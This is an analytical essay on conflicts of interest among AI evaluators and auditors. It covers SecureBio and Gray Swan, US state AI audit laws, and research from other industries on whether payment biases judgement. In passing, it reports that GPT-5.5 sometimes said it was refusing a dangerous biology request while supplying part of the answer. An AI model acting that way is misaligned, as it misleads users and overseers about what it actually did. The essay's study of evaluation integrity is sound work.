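The suppliers have less power than this list suggests. Anthropic decided what counted as a notable score and concluded from the combined scores that the model may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. It also plans to drop SecureBio's DNA-screening test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically. A law that required a particular test would prevent developers from dropping it and make the test's owner much more powerful.

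The card's account of these tests does not include what Anthropic paid. AI testing is presumably a sideline for Dyno Therapeutics, which develops gene therapies, so a mandate would matter much less to it than to Gray Swan or SecureBio.

Although Gray Swan grew without SB 1047, law already accounts for some of the demand for outside testing. Anthropic says it engages external evaluators under its compliance framework, which covers California's law on advanced AI and the EU's AI Act.

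### SecureBio and the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, such as why an experiment failed. SecureBio made it with the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's non-profit. According to *Call notes with SecureBio*, the two organizations had also worked together on ways to stop AI models from gaining dangerous skills in pathogen engineering, with the center leading on computing. If governments adopt the test, the center will gain influence over how they measure biological danger.

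Developers and philanthropists helped pay for the test. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include large developers, supported it through the AI Safety Fund, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to compare models with groups of experts working together. In early 2026, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *SecureBio AI* that the test was referred to throughout a US House committee hearing on AI and biology. SecureBio will also supply the test to the European Commission as part of the Commission's framework for assessing models.

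SecureBio is a charity under US tax law, and it told experts who contributed to one of its projects that it did not intend to make money from the results. Charities can still charge for services. Mueller and Donoughe say its funding includes a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, licences sold to several developers, and American and European government contracts. SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025.

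OpenAI also covered SecureBio's costs for evaluating GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At the time, SecureBio was waiting for a decision on a much larger grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board. The foundation later gave SecureBio $17.2 million to detect disease outbreaks. SecureBio's AI and detection divisions have separate leaders and budgets, but someone on the AI side could still soften a report to protect a colleague's grant.

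The evidence so far suggests that this did not happen. While the grant was undecided, SecureBio published a report that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it was refusing a dangerous request and then supplied part of the answer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the next model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted either finding published, but neither shows how SecureBio would handle a finding that might delay a release.

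SecureBio promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding, never to accept payment that depends on the results, and not to let developers redact unfavourable findings. Its short post about GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention who paid.

Regardless of who pays, a tester may also have helped design the model it tests. Mueller and Donoughe write that SecureBio gave developers lists of dangerous topics and datasets for filtering what models learn, and that these fed directly into the design of several models. If SecureBio then tests one of those models, it is partly checking its own work, because a bad result might show that the filtering had failed. Specialists are scarce, so developers benefit from having the same ones do both jobs, but readers of the test report should know about the earlier work.

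SecureBio's part in policy is mostly technical advice. In 2025 it gave a national security briefing, presented to a committee that advises on export controls, and briefed CAISI staff who were working on biological standards. Mueller and Donoughe say the team put substantial effort into aligning its work with "the institutions that shape audit expectations and safety norms". This work influences future rules but is some way short of campaigning for a mandate. The post about GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to promoting SecureBio's own services by saying that the need for outside assessment grows as models improve, which is probably true but is also what any supplier would say.

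### What a non-profit gains from a mandate

Nobody owns shares in SecureBio. It must spend any surplus on its charitable purpose, and its founders cannot sell the organisation and keep the proceeds. Two of the five terms in the formula for an advocate's gain from a mandate, the valuation multiple and the advocate's holding, therefore do not apply to it.

The other three terms still produce income. With the same invented figures, an organisation with 20% of the market would receive $2 million a year. A non-profit could use this to hire ten researchers at $200,000 each. Its existing staff would have more secure jobs, and its director would run a larger organisation and might earn a higher salary. But no founder would gain $4 million, as the shareholder did in the earlier example.

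Shareholders can also profit sooner than non-profit staff, because investors may pay more for a company's shares as soon as a bill looks likely to pass, before anyone has run a test. Staff at a non-profit benefit only as the work arrives, and some of the income from it may replace grants they would have received anyway.

Influence may be the larger gain. A regulator that adopts a non-profit's test will probably ask the non-profit's staff how to interpret the results, when to update the questions and which scores are worrying. The staff would then have a reason to defend the test even after it stopped being useful. Anthropic could drop the DNA-screening test whenever it chose, but a regulator might need years to change its rules.

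Non-profit status can also change, as it did when Apollo Research became a company. SecureBio's leaders have no documented personal financial stake in a testing mandate, beyond the interest any employee has in a salary.

### SecureDNA and the campaign for DNA screening

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded SecureBio and SecureDNA. SecureDNA is a non-profit foundation that offers free software for checking synthetic DNA orders against a database of dangerous sequences while keeping the orders private. It does not test AI models.

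In June 2026 Esvelt signed an open letter asking Congress to make such screening compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This is the clearest case of someone connected to these suppliers arguing for a mandate, but the mandate would apply to companies that sell DNA and DNA-making machines and would not require anyone to test an AI model.

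The letter identifies Esvelt only by his post at MIT. SecureDNA is free, so a mandate would bring it users rather than fees, and Esvelt has no documented personal financial stake. He still has an interest that readers might want to know about, because more users would make SecureDNA more important and could help it raise money. The letter lists another signatory, Kevin Flyangolts, as chief executive of Aclid, which sells screening software. His financial interest is greater, but readers who know what Aclid does can see it from his job title.

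Other signatories fit Yandle's model better than anyone in the Gray Swan dispute. The heads of the synthetic DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed. According to the letter, many of the largest suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, an expense that less careful competitors can avoid. A mandate would impose that expense on everyone. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also signed, asking for rules on a different industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out that their own technology had helped to create the threat.

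The letter also shows that these interests are a poor guide to whether a rule is good. Its signatories include Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, and the letter says the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. Scientists had recognised the danger long before today's AI companies existed.

### Deloitte and the former Gryphon Scientific team

The professional-services firm Deloitte (2024) announced on 29 April 2024 that it had bought almost all the assets of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy with experience of AI. Gryphon's staff were to join Deloitte, which later helped build the long virology tasks in Anthropic's system card. Deloitte is a commercial firm whose partners share in its profits. AI testing can be only a tiny part of its income, and no one there has a documented personal stake in an AI testing law.

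The purchase complicates Hendrycks's defence of SB 1047. He likened the bill's audits to the work of an accounting firm such as PwC, but by then Deloitte, one of PwC's main competitors, had already bought a team of biosecurity specialists. Deloitte could have offered both to check a developer's records and to advise on whether the biological tests were any good.

Deloitte could gain more from an audit law than Gray Swan, although nobody accused Deloitte of writing one. Deloitte could do both the auditing and the testing, while a small testing company would depend on auditors to hire it. If Deloitte had also helped design the developer's tests, its auditors would be judging their colleagues' work.

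## Laws that require or regulate AI audits

An advocate who owns shares in a testing company gains little from a law unless it requires someone to pay for tests or audits, and few laws do. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for the largest AI developers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three. Only the Illinois law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Two other California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, set standards for AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one.

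| Law | Must developers buy an audit? | Who may audit | Who chooses and pays | Ties it bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Any competent third party | The developer | A financial interest of either party in the other; fees that depend on the result |
| California SB 53 | No | Not covered | Not covered | None |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not covered | Not covered | None |
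| California AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | Not specified, but the audited company may pay | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work |
| California SB 813 | No | Auditors can apply for a state designation | Not specified, but the assessed company may pay market rates | Fees that depend on the result; operational dependence on the assessed company |

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

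Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill enacted the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires companies to hire an auditor every year if they train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets these criteria.

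The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover, but it does not prescribe any test or set a maximum acceptable score. The auditor therefore mostly checks whether the developer kept its own promises, and a developer that promised little will find the audit easier to pass. Hendrycks described SB 1047's audits as checks on whether developers had done what they said, but that description fits the Illinois audits better.

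A clause in the same part of the Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a developer states that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, an auditor will need to judge whether the evidence supports that, which few accountants could do. The Act also requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by subcontracting to evaluators, which is probably the main way a company like Gray Swan or a non-profit like SecureBio would earn money from the law.

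The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which cannot depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must see unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

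The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares surely count, but other business between an auditor and a developer is harder to classify. Gray Swan sells testing tools to most of the companies the law is likely to cover, SecureBio licenses tests to several developers, and METR accepts free use of their models. A strict reading would disqualify many of the most experienced evaluators from acting as auditors. Under a loose reading, a developer could hire an auditor that gets most of its other income from that developer.

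In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write that many evaluation labs have research relationships with developers, and that this is "the one arrangement the statute forbids". This overstates the ban, because the Illinois Act bars financial interests, and a research relationship need not involve one. They also founded AIQA Global, an AI assurance company that would have fewer competitors if evaluation labs could not audit, and a note under the column gives their positions there. They are right that the Act creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors.

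All these restrictions concern ties between an auditor and the developer it audits. They address the concern that evaluators are too lenient, but don't cover advocates who own part of an auditor. If the Illinois bill had been before legislators in July 2024, Hendrycks could have campaigned for it while holding his stake in Gray Swan, and Gray Swan could still have bid for audit work.

The new market may be small at first. In the hypothetical example used earlier, ten developers paying $1 million each would spend $10 million a year, a quarter of what Gray Swan raised from investors in May 2026. Accounting firms could take much of that spending. Evaluators would earn far more from a law that required specialists to test each model for biological misuse than from one that required an annual compliance check.

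### Audit duties that California and New York dropped

California nearly required audits a year before Illinois did. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group of experts. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group argued for outside assessment of advanced models. Senator Wiener intended his next bill, SB 53, to turn the group's recommendations into law.

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, records that Wiener agreed to add a requirement for annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have begun in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The committee therefore expected the law to create demand that auditors could not yet meet.

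Unlike with SB 1047's audit mandate, the committee recorded the source of the SB 53 clause, the governor's working group. That makes it harder to attribute the clause to an advocate who would profit from it.

The clause did not fit the working group's reasoning very well, though. The group valued outside evaluators partly for their "lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers", and it distinguished contractors from independent third parties. Under the SB 53 amendment, each developer would have hired its own auditor, creating the kind of contractual tie the group hoped to avoid.

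By September, SB 53 no longer required audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that requirement among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The bill's opponents at that point were the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and other business groups wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported the narrower bill. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, did not, and the Secure AI Project took its place.

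SB 53 still gives developers a mild reason to use outside evaluators. Developers must describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when they release a model, they must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could presumably comply by saying so, but it would look bad beside competitors that had used several. Illinois copied both disclosure requirements.

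New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in 2025, required independent audits of large developers. The California committee's July analysis called this arguably the most significant difference between the New York and California bills. The final New York law has no such requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Of these four state bills with an audit mandate, one was vetoed, two lost the mandate before becoming law, and one became law with it. The earlier calculation of an advocate's expected gain used a 50% chance of success, which now looks high. Someone who bought shares in a testing company in early 2024, hoping for a state mandate, would have to wait about four years for the first compulsory audit.

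### California's standards for auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. That definition probably excludes much of what evaluators now do before a model's release, such as measuring the model's knowledge of virology.

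Registering looks fairly easy. An auditor pays a fee that cannot exceed the cost of running the scheme, describes its services and procedures, and lists any certifications, but takes no examination. A register this open would shut out few competitors, so it offers little to Yandle's bootleggers. The public would also learn little from it about auditors' interests, since the law does not require them to list their owners or funders.

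The independence rules changed considerably before enactment. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version in which an auditor could have no financial interest in the audited company apart from its fee. The enacted law bars only interests that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence or objectivity, so an auditor with a trivial shareholding might be allowed to proceed. But the final rule also covers business, employment and other relationships, so it could apply to a large contract for testing tools that a loose reading of the Illinois law would exclude.

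The enacted law has a weaker rule on jobs than the 2025 version, which barred an auditor from accepting employment with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The enacted law bars people working on an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part, so they can apply the day after they finish. This does little to address the worry that evaluators go easy on developers they would like to work for. The law is stricter about people who move from the company to the auditor. An auditor cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

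The enacted law also forbids auditors from evaluating their own work. For instance, if SecureBio had materially designed a developer's system for filtering training data, it could not later conduct a covered audit of that system. The same rule would apply to a testing company that had built the evaluations under review.

The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as complying with these independence rules if they meet their own profession's standards, which include independence requirements. If one of them breaks the law, the agency refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. The accounting profession's rules, which predate AI testing, would determine whether a firm like Deloitte could both build a client's biological tests and audit that client.

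SB 813 creates a voluntary designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with particular expertise in AI risk. The Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can apply and what qualifies them. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to engage one of these organisations or undergo a covered audit. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, but must not depend on that company operationally or accept a fee that varies with the result. It must also report funding changes relevant to its independence each year, which is more than AB 1405 requires of ordinary auditors.

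Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given developers a much stronger reason to pay for certification. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill at one stage gave developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified the model. Legislators later replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to rebut. For a company facing claims after a disaster, either protection could have been worth far more than the price of certification, so the bill would have created a market for certification without requiring developers to obtain it.

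Legislators later removed that protection too. In the enacted version, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer might still buy an audit to show a jury that it had been careful, but the incentive is much weaker.

The law gives evaluators some influence over the rules for their own industry. The agency must consult, as appropriate, with AI auditors and developers, among others, and must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not bar members of these groups from owning part of an organisation that plans to apply for designation. SB 1047 would have set a stricter conflict-of-interest rule for its proposed board.

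Standards can also make a later mandate easier to pass. The Senate committee said in its 2025 analysis that AB 1405 would prepare for audits "should such auditing be required by law in the future". An investor in an audit company might welcome the two California laws for that reason, although neither guarantees the company customers.

### European rules and a federal draft

The EU relies heavily on developers' own risk assessments. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws, under which developers generally assess and disclose their own risks. Developers can also show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm. This commitment doesn't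 apply if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer made a reasonable effort to find an evaluator and failed.

For evaluators of biological misuse, the code may be more useful than an audit law because it calls for tests of the model itself. But its exceptions limit how much work it guarantees, and developers can decline to sign it. The European Commission also buys biological testing directly, through its contract with FAR.AI's consortium, so some of Europe's demand does not depend on developers.

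In June 2026 two members of the US Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would go further than Illinois. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year to assess whether they had complied and whether their safety measures were adequate. The twice-yearly schedule and the assessment of adequacy would both create more work for specialists. A federal centre would license the organisations and set rules on their conflicts of interest.

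### Who backed the laws

The advocacy group Fathom sponsored SB 813. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) named it as the bill's source in January 2026, and the Assembly committee named it as the sponsor in July. Fathom has also promoted independent verification outside California. When Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, Fathom called the state the second to advance the model. Virginia's governor had approved a law on independent verification organisations in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

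A sponsor with ties to future verification organisations would be in much the same position as Hendrycks in 2024. The Assembly committee's analysis does not cover Fathom's funders or business ties, so a legislator who relied on it could not have judged whether Fathom had such an interest. The omission is not evidence that it did, but it shows how little has changed since SB 1047, when the public learned about Hendrycks's stake from Gray Swan's launch and not from the legislature.

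Some other supporters' interests are easier to see. Eticas, which audits algorithms, backed SB 813, and a state designation could help it win clients. In its letter supporting both California bills, Omidyar Network (2026) describes its work as philanthropy and investment. Unlike a pure grant-maker, an investor could own shares in an AI auditor, but Omidyar's support for the bills is not evidence that it does.

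Some supporters of AB 1405 presented a larger audit industry as a benefit. TechEquity Action told the Senate committee that the bill would create "a new professional sector of AI auditors" and high-quality jobs in California. The bill's author, Bauer-Kahan, sponsored it herself, with no outside sponsor.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, opposed the 2025 version of AB 1405. It argued that AI auditing lacked agreed standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources, and that lawmakers should prefer tools such as impact assessments. The first two complaints are odd reasons to oppose a bill that set rules for auditors. The alliance also objected more broadly to any law that created an auditing regime for private companies' AI. Its members have a clear financial interest in that position because they could end up paying for the audits.

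OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, even though both will probably have to pay for audits under it. Their support weakens the idea that evaluators forced a market on unwilling customers. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue do not have to buy the audits, so the bill's appeal probably wasn't that it would hurt smaller rivals. A more likely attraction is that developers can cite an outside auditor's approval while still choosing the auditor.

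Anthropic wants to go further than Illinois. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties in four areas, including biological weapons. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would bar evaluators from holding a financial interest in the developer. The company also suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not rely on any one company. Anthropic already buys biological testing of its models, and its proposal would probably increase demand for such testing more than the other proposals would.

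## Evidence on whether financial ties change judgement

Illinois bars an auditor from holding a financial interest in the developer it audits, on the assumption that money could affect the result. Researchers have tested that assumption in several older industries, mostly by studying people paid by the company they were judging, as an evaluator working for a developer is. There is much less research on people who warn the public about a danger and also stand to gain from a remedy, as Hendrycks did.

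### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order has required many of the state's most polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

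In the system studied in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories and auditors both said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

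The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system in 2009 and 2010 for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. They made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
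- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of those factories and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The results were worse for soot and dust from boilers, where auditors put 93% of factories within the limit but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Honest error would not explain why almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention, when only 19% of the repeat readings did.

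Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. As a result, the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the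 researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the new system almost certainly caused these changes. But they introduced all its parts together, so the experiment cannot show that changing who pays would have been enough. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the parts would work alone. A factory that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee, and without repeat readings it could pay the auditor on the side. Paying auditors for accuracy does seem to have had its own effect, since reported pollution jumped when this began, but the evidence is weaker because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time.

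The result also applies only loosely to AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors made numbers up, whereas the main critics of METR and SecureBio worry about softer wording and questions that an evaluator chose not to pursue, rather than fabrication. An outsider can catch an invented pollution reading by measuring again with the same equipment, but nobody can check an evaluator's judgement that a model would give a novice only modest help with a biological weapon in the same way. A bias in that judgement could therefore be smaller than Gujarat's and still be harder to find.

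### Bond ratings and drug trials

Credit ratings involve more judgement than pollution readings. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) could use Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark for S&P's.

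Jiang and colleagues looked at corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After issuers began paying, S&P's ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to cut a borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A stronger economy can't explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

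This is good evidence that the source of the money affected the ratings. It is weaker than evidence from an experiment because S&P chose when to switch and may have changed other practices around the same time. It also does not show that the higher ratings were wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting which bonds would default, and argued that their ratings had become more informative. One possible reason is that a company tells more to an agency it has hired.

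AI evaluators can make the same argument. A developer that invites an evaluator may show it evidence that outsiders never see, and a more favourable report might reflect that evidence rather than gratitude. Economists could check the bond ratings against later defaults. An equivalent check on a biological evaluation would require waiting for an attack, or for many years without one, and even then it would be hard to tell what part the model had played.

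Medicine has the largest body of evidence. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (margin of error 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on whether sponsored studies under-reported harms, too few to tell.

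Sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on the standard checks of research method. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. A reader who checked only the methods could easily miss this, and the same may be true of a sponsored AI evaluation that has a sound test but a summary more favourable than its results support.

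The review cannot show that sponsorship caused the difference, because nobody assigned sponsors at random. A manufacturer may pay mainly for trials of products it already expects to succeed. Cochrane's reviewers attribute the gap to biases that the standard checks miss, which is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it. Companies can also fund people whose work already suits them, the same selection effect that Greenwood satirised in AI safety. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) discusses this as selective funding and stresses that the researchers may be doing nothing improper.

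The stakes that worry critics of safety advocates are more like personal financial ties than sponsorship. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a study of randomised drug trials in which lead researchers with financial ties to a company were more likely to report positive results. This is only a correlation, since companies may seek out researchers who work on promising drugs. This evidence of bias also comes from medicine, although the paper is about research on language and AI.

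In all these cases the judge leaned towards the company that was paying, which wanted good news. The studies therefore give much more support to Bauer-Kahan's worry that evaluators hold back criticism than to Andreessen's claim that experts exaggerate danger for money. If developers' payments bias AI evaluations in the same way, published reports will understate the risk of biological misuse.

But a client may want bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which participants acted as raters working for investors. Their ratings shifted with the client's investment position, and an investor betting against a company would presumably prefer a low rating. The bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors of its own. The evidence, which the researchers called preliminary, suggests that people lean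 towards the conclusions their client wants, and a company selling protection could want alarming ones.

### Warnings from people with something to sell

The best study of alarm concerns the 2009 H1N1 swine flu pandemic, when newspapers asked academics how worried people should be. For *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* (2013), Mandeville, O'Neill and colleagues collected British newspaper articles from the pandemic's early months. They recorded each quoted academic's view of the risk, compared it with official estimates, and noted whether the academic promoted antiviral drugs or vaccines. They then searched separately for each academic's competing interests.

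Academics who promoted antivirals during the swine flu pandemic were eight times more likely to have links with the drug industry than those who did not comment on the drugs, according to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's statement *Swine flu pandemic health experts with pharma links*. Academics with competing interests also tended to rate the risk from swine flu higher. Only 3 of the 425 articles studied mentioned that the academic might have a competing interest.

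Mandeville's study is the closest match to the charge against safety advocates, because it concerns experts who warned of an epidemic while they had ties to companies selling a remedy. Mandeville cautiously reported "some evidence" of an association between these ties and higher risk ratings. Drug companies have good reason to hire influenza specialists, who may fear influenza more than other academics because they know more about it. An academic who rated the risk above the official estimate was not necessarily exaggerating, since officials can underestimate a new virus. The study also counted grants, speakers' fees and advisory roles alongside shares, so it cannot isolate the effect of owning part of a company.

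A better-known case comes from airport security. Michael Chertoff was US secretary of homeland security from 2005 to 2009, then founded the Chertoff Group, a consulting firm. On Christmas Day 2009, a man tried to bomb an airliner bound for the United States. Kindy (2010) reported in *Ex-Homeland Security chief head said to abuse public trust* that Chertoff gave dozens of interviews over the following week urging the government to buy more full-body scanners. He rarely mentioned that one of his firm's clients, Rapiscan Systems, made them.

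Common Dreams (2010), a left-wing news site, accused Chertoff of promoting the scanners "without disclosing his relationship to Rapiscan". That is a little too strong, because he acknowledged the tie when CNN asked about it. But HuffPost's *Fear Pays* reported that he had also written a Washington Post article in favour of the scanners without disclosing the tie. That omission is harder to excuse than one in a live interview, where there may be little time for disclosure.

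Gawker's *Why Is Michael Chertoff So Excited About Full-Body Scanners?* quotes Chertoff telling NPR, the American public radio network, that government tests had shown that the scanners worked, did not slow down passengers and could protect privacy. Few listeners could check those tests, so his client was relevant to how much they should trust his account.

Chertoff can also point out that, like Hendrycks, he held his view before he had a financial stake in it. According to the Washington Post, as quoted in SourceWatch's *Chertoff Group*, he had supported the technology since his time in government, and his department ordered its first five scanners from Rapiscan in 2005. His firm did not exist until four years later. The client might still explain why he gave so many interviews, or which drawbacks he left out of them. Nobody knows what he would have said in 2009 without the client, so his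 case alone can't settle this.

Chertoff's advocacy was much more closely connected to a sale than Hendrycks's. He was asking the government to buy a type of machine that his client already sold to it, whereas SB 1047 would not have obliged anyone to buy from Gray Swan. Common Dreams quoted a Reuters report that shares in some scanner makers had jumped within days of the attack. Chertoff had also run the department that bought from Rapiscan before Rapiscan became his client. That raises the separate question of whether officials favour companies they hope to work for later, though nothing here shows that he did.

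### Paid evaluation of AI

No published study appears to compare what paid and unpaid evaluators find when they test the same AI model. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to establish how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgements. They took seriously the possibility that evaluators could be biased for or against a model, and opposed paying them more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

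Public data on AI test results are too limited to show whether financial ties change evaluators' judgement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. The researchers found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%, though different settings or chance could account for much of the disagreement. The researchers recorded whether a result came from the developer or an outsider, but not whether the developer had paid the outsider, and they did not report whether developers' scores were usually higher.

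Developers often publish no third-party evaluations of their models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, and only eight included any such evaluation.

Researchers could already test whether developers report inflated scores for their own models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) matched developers' scores on thirteen benchmarks with 824 measurements by Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm. A consistent gap in the developers' favour would be worth knowing about, but it would be weak evidence about paid evaluators, because it would compare developers' own results with an outsider's, and most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with biological weapons.

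A developer can sometimes get a better score without influencing the evaluator's judgement. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Other researchers had estimated that testing 20 versions would raise the best score by about 50 points on average, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Publishing only the best score is misleading, even if the evaluator produced every score honestly.

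Dave and colleagues also simulated a market in which the evaluator sells developers extra attempts and early access to new tests. Language models played the developers and other organisations. In both paired runs, the gap between a model's published scores and how well it served its users widened slightly, by 0.011 and 0.008 on the simulation's scale. But the market became less concentrated, whereas in a simpler version without language models it had tended to become more concentrated. Two simulation runs are not evidence about real evaluators, and the researchers treat such results as hypotheses to test.

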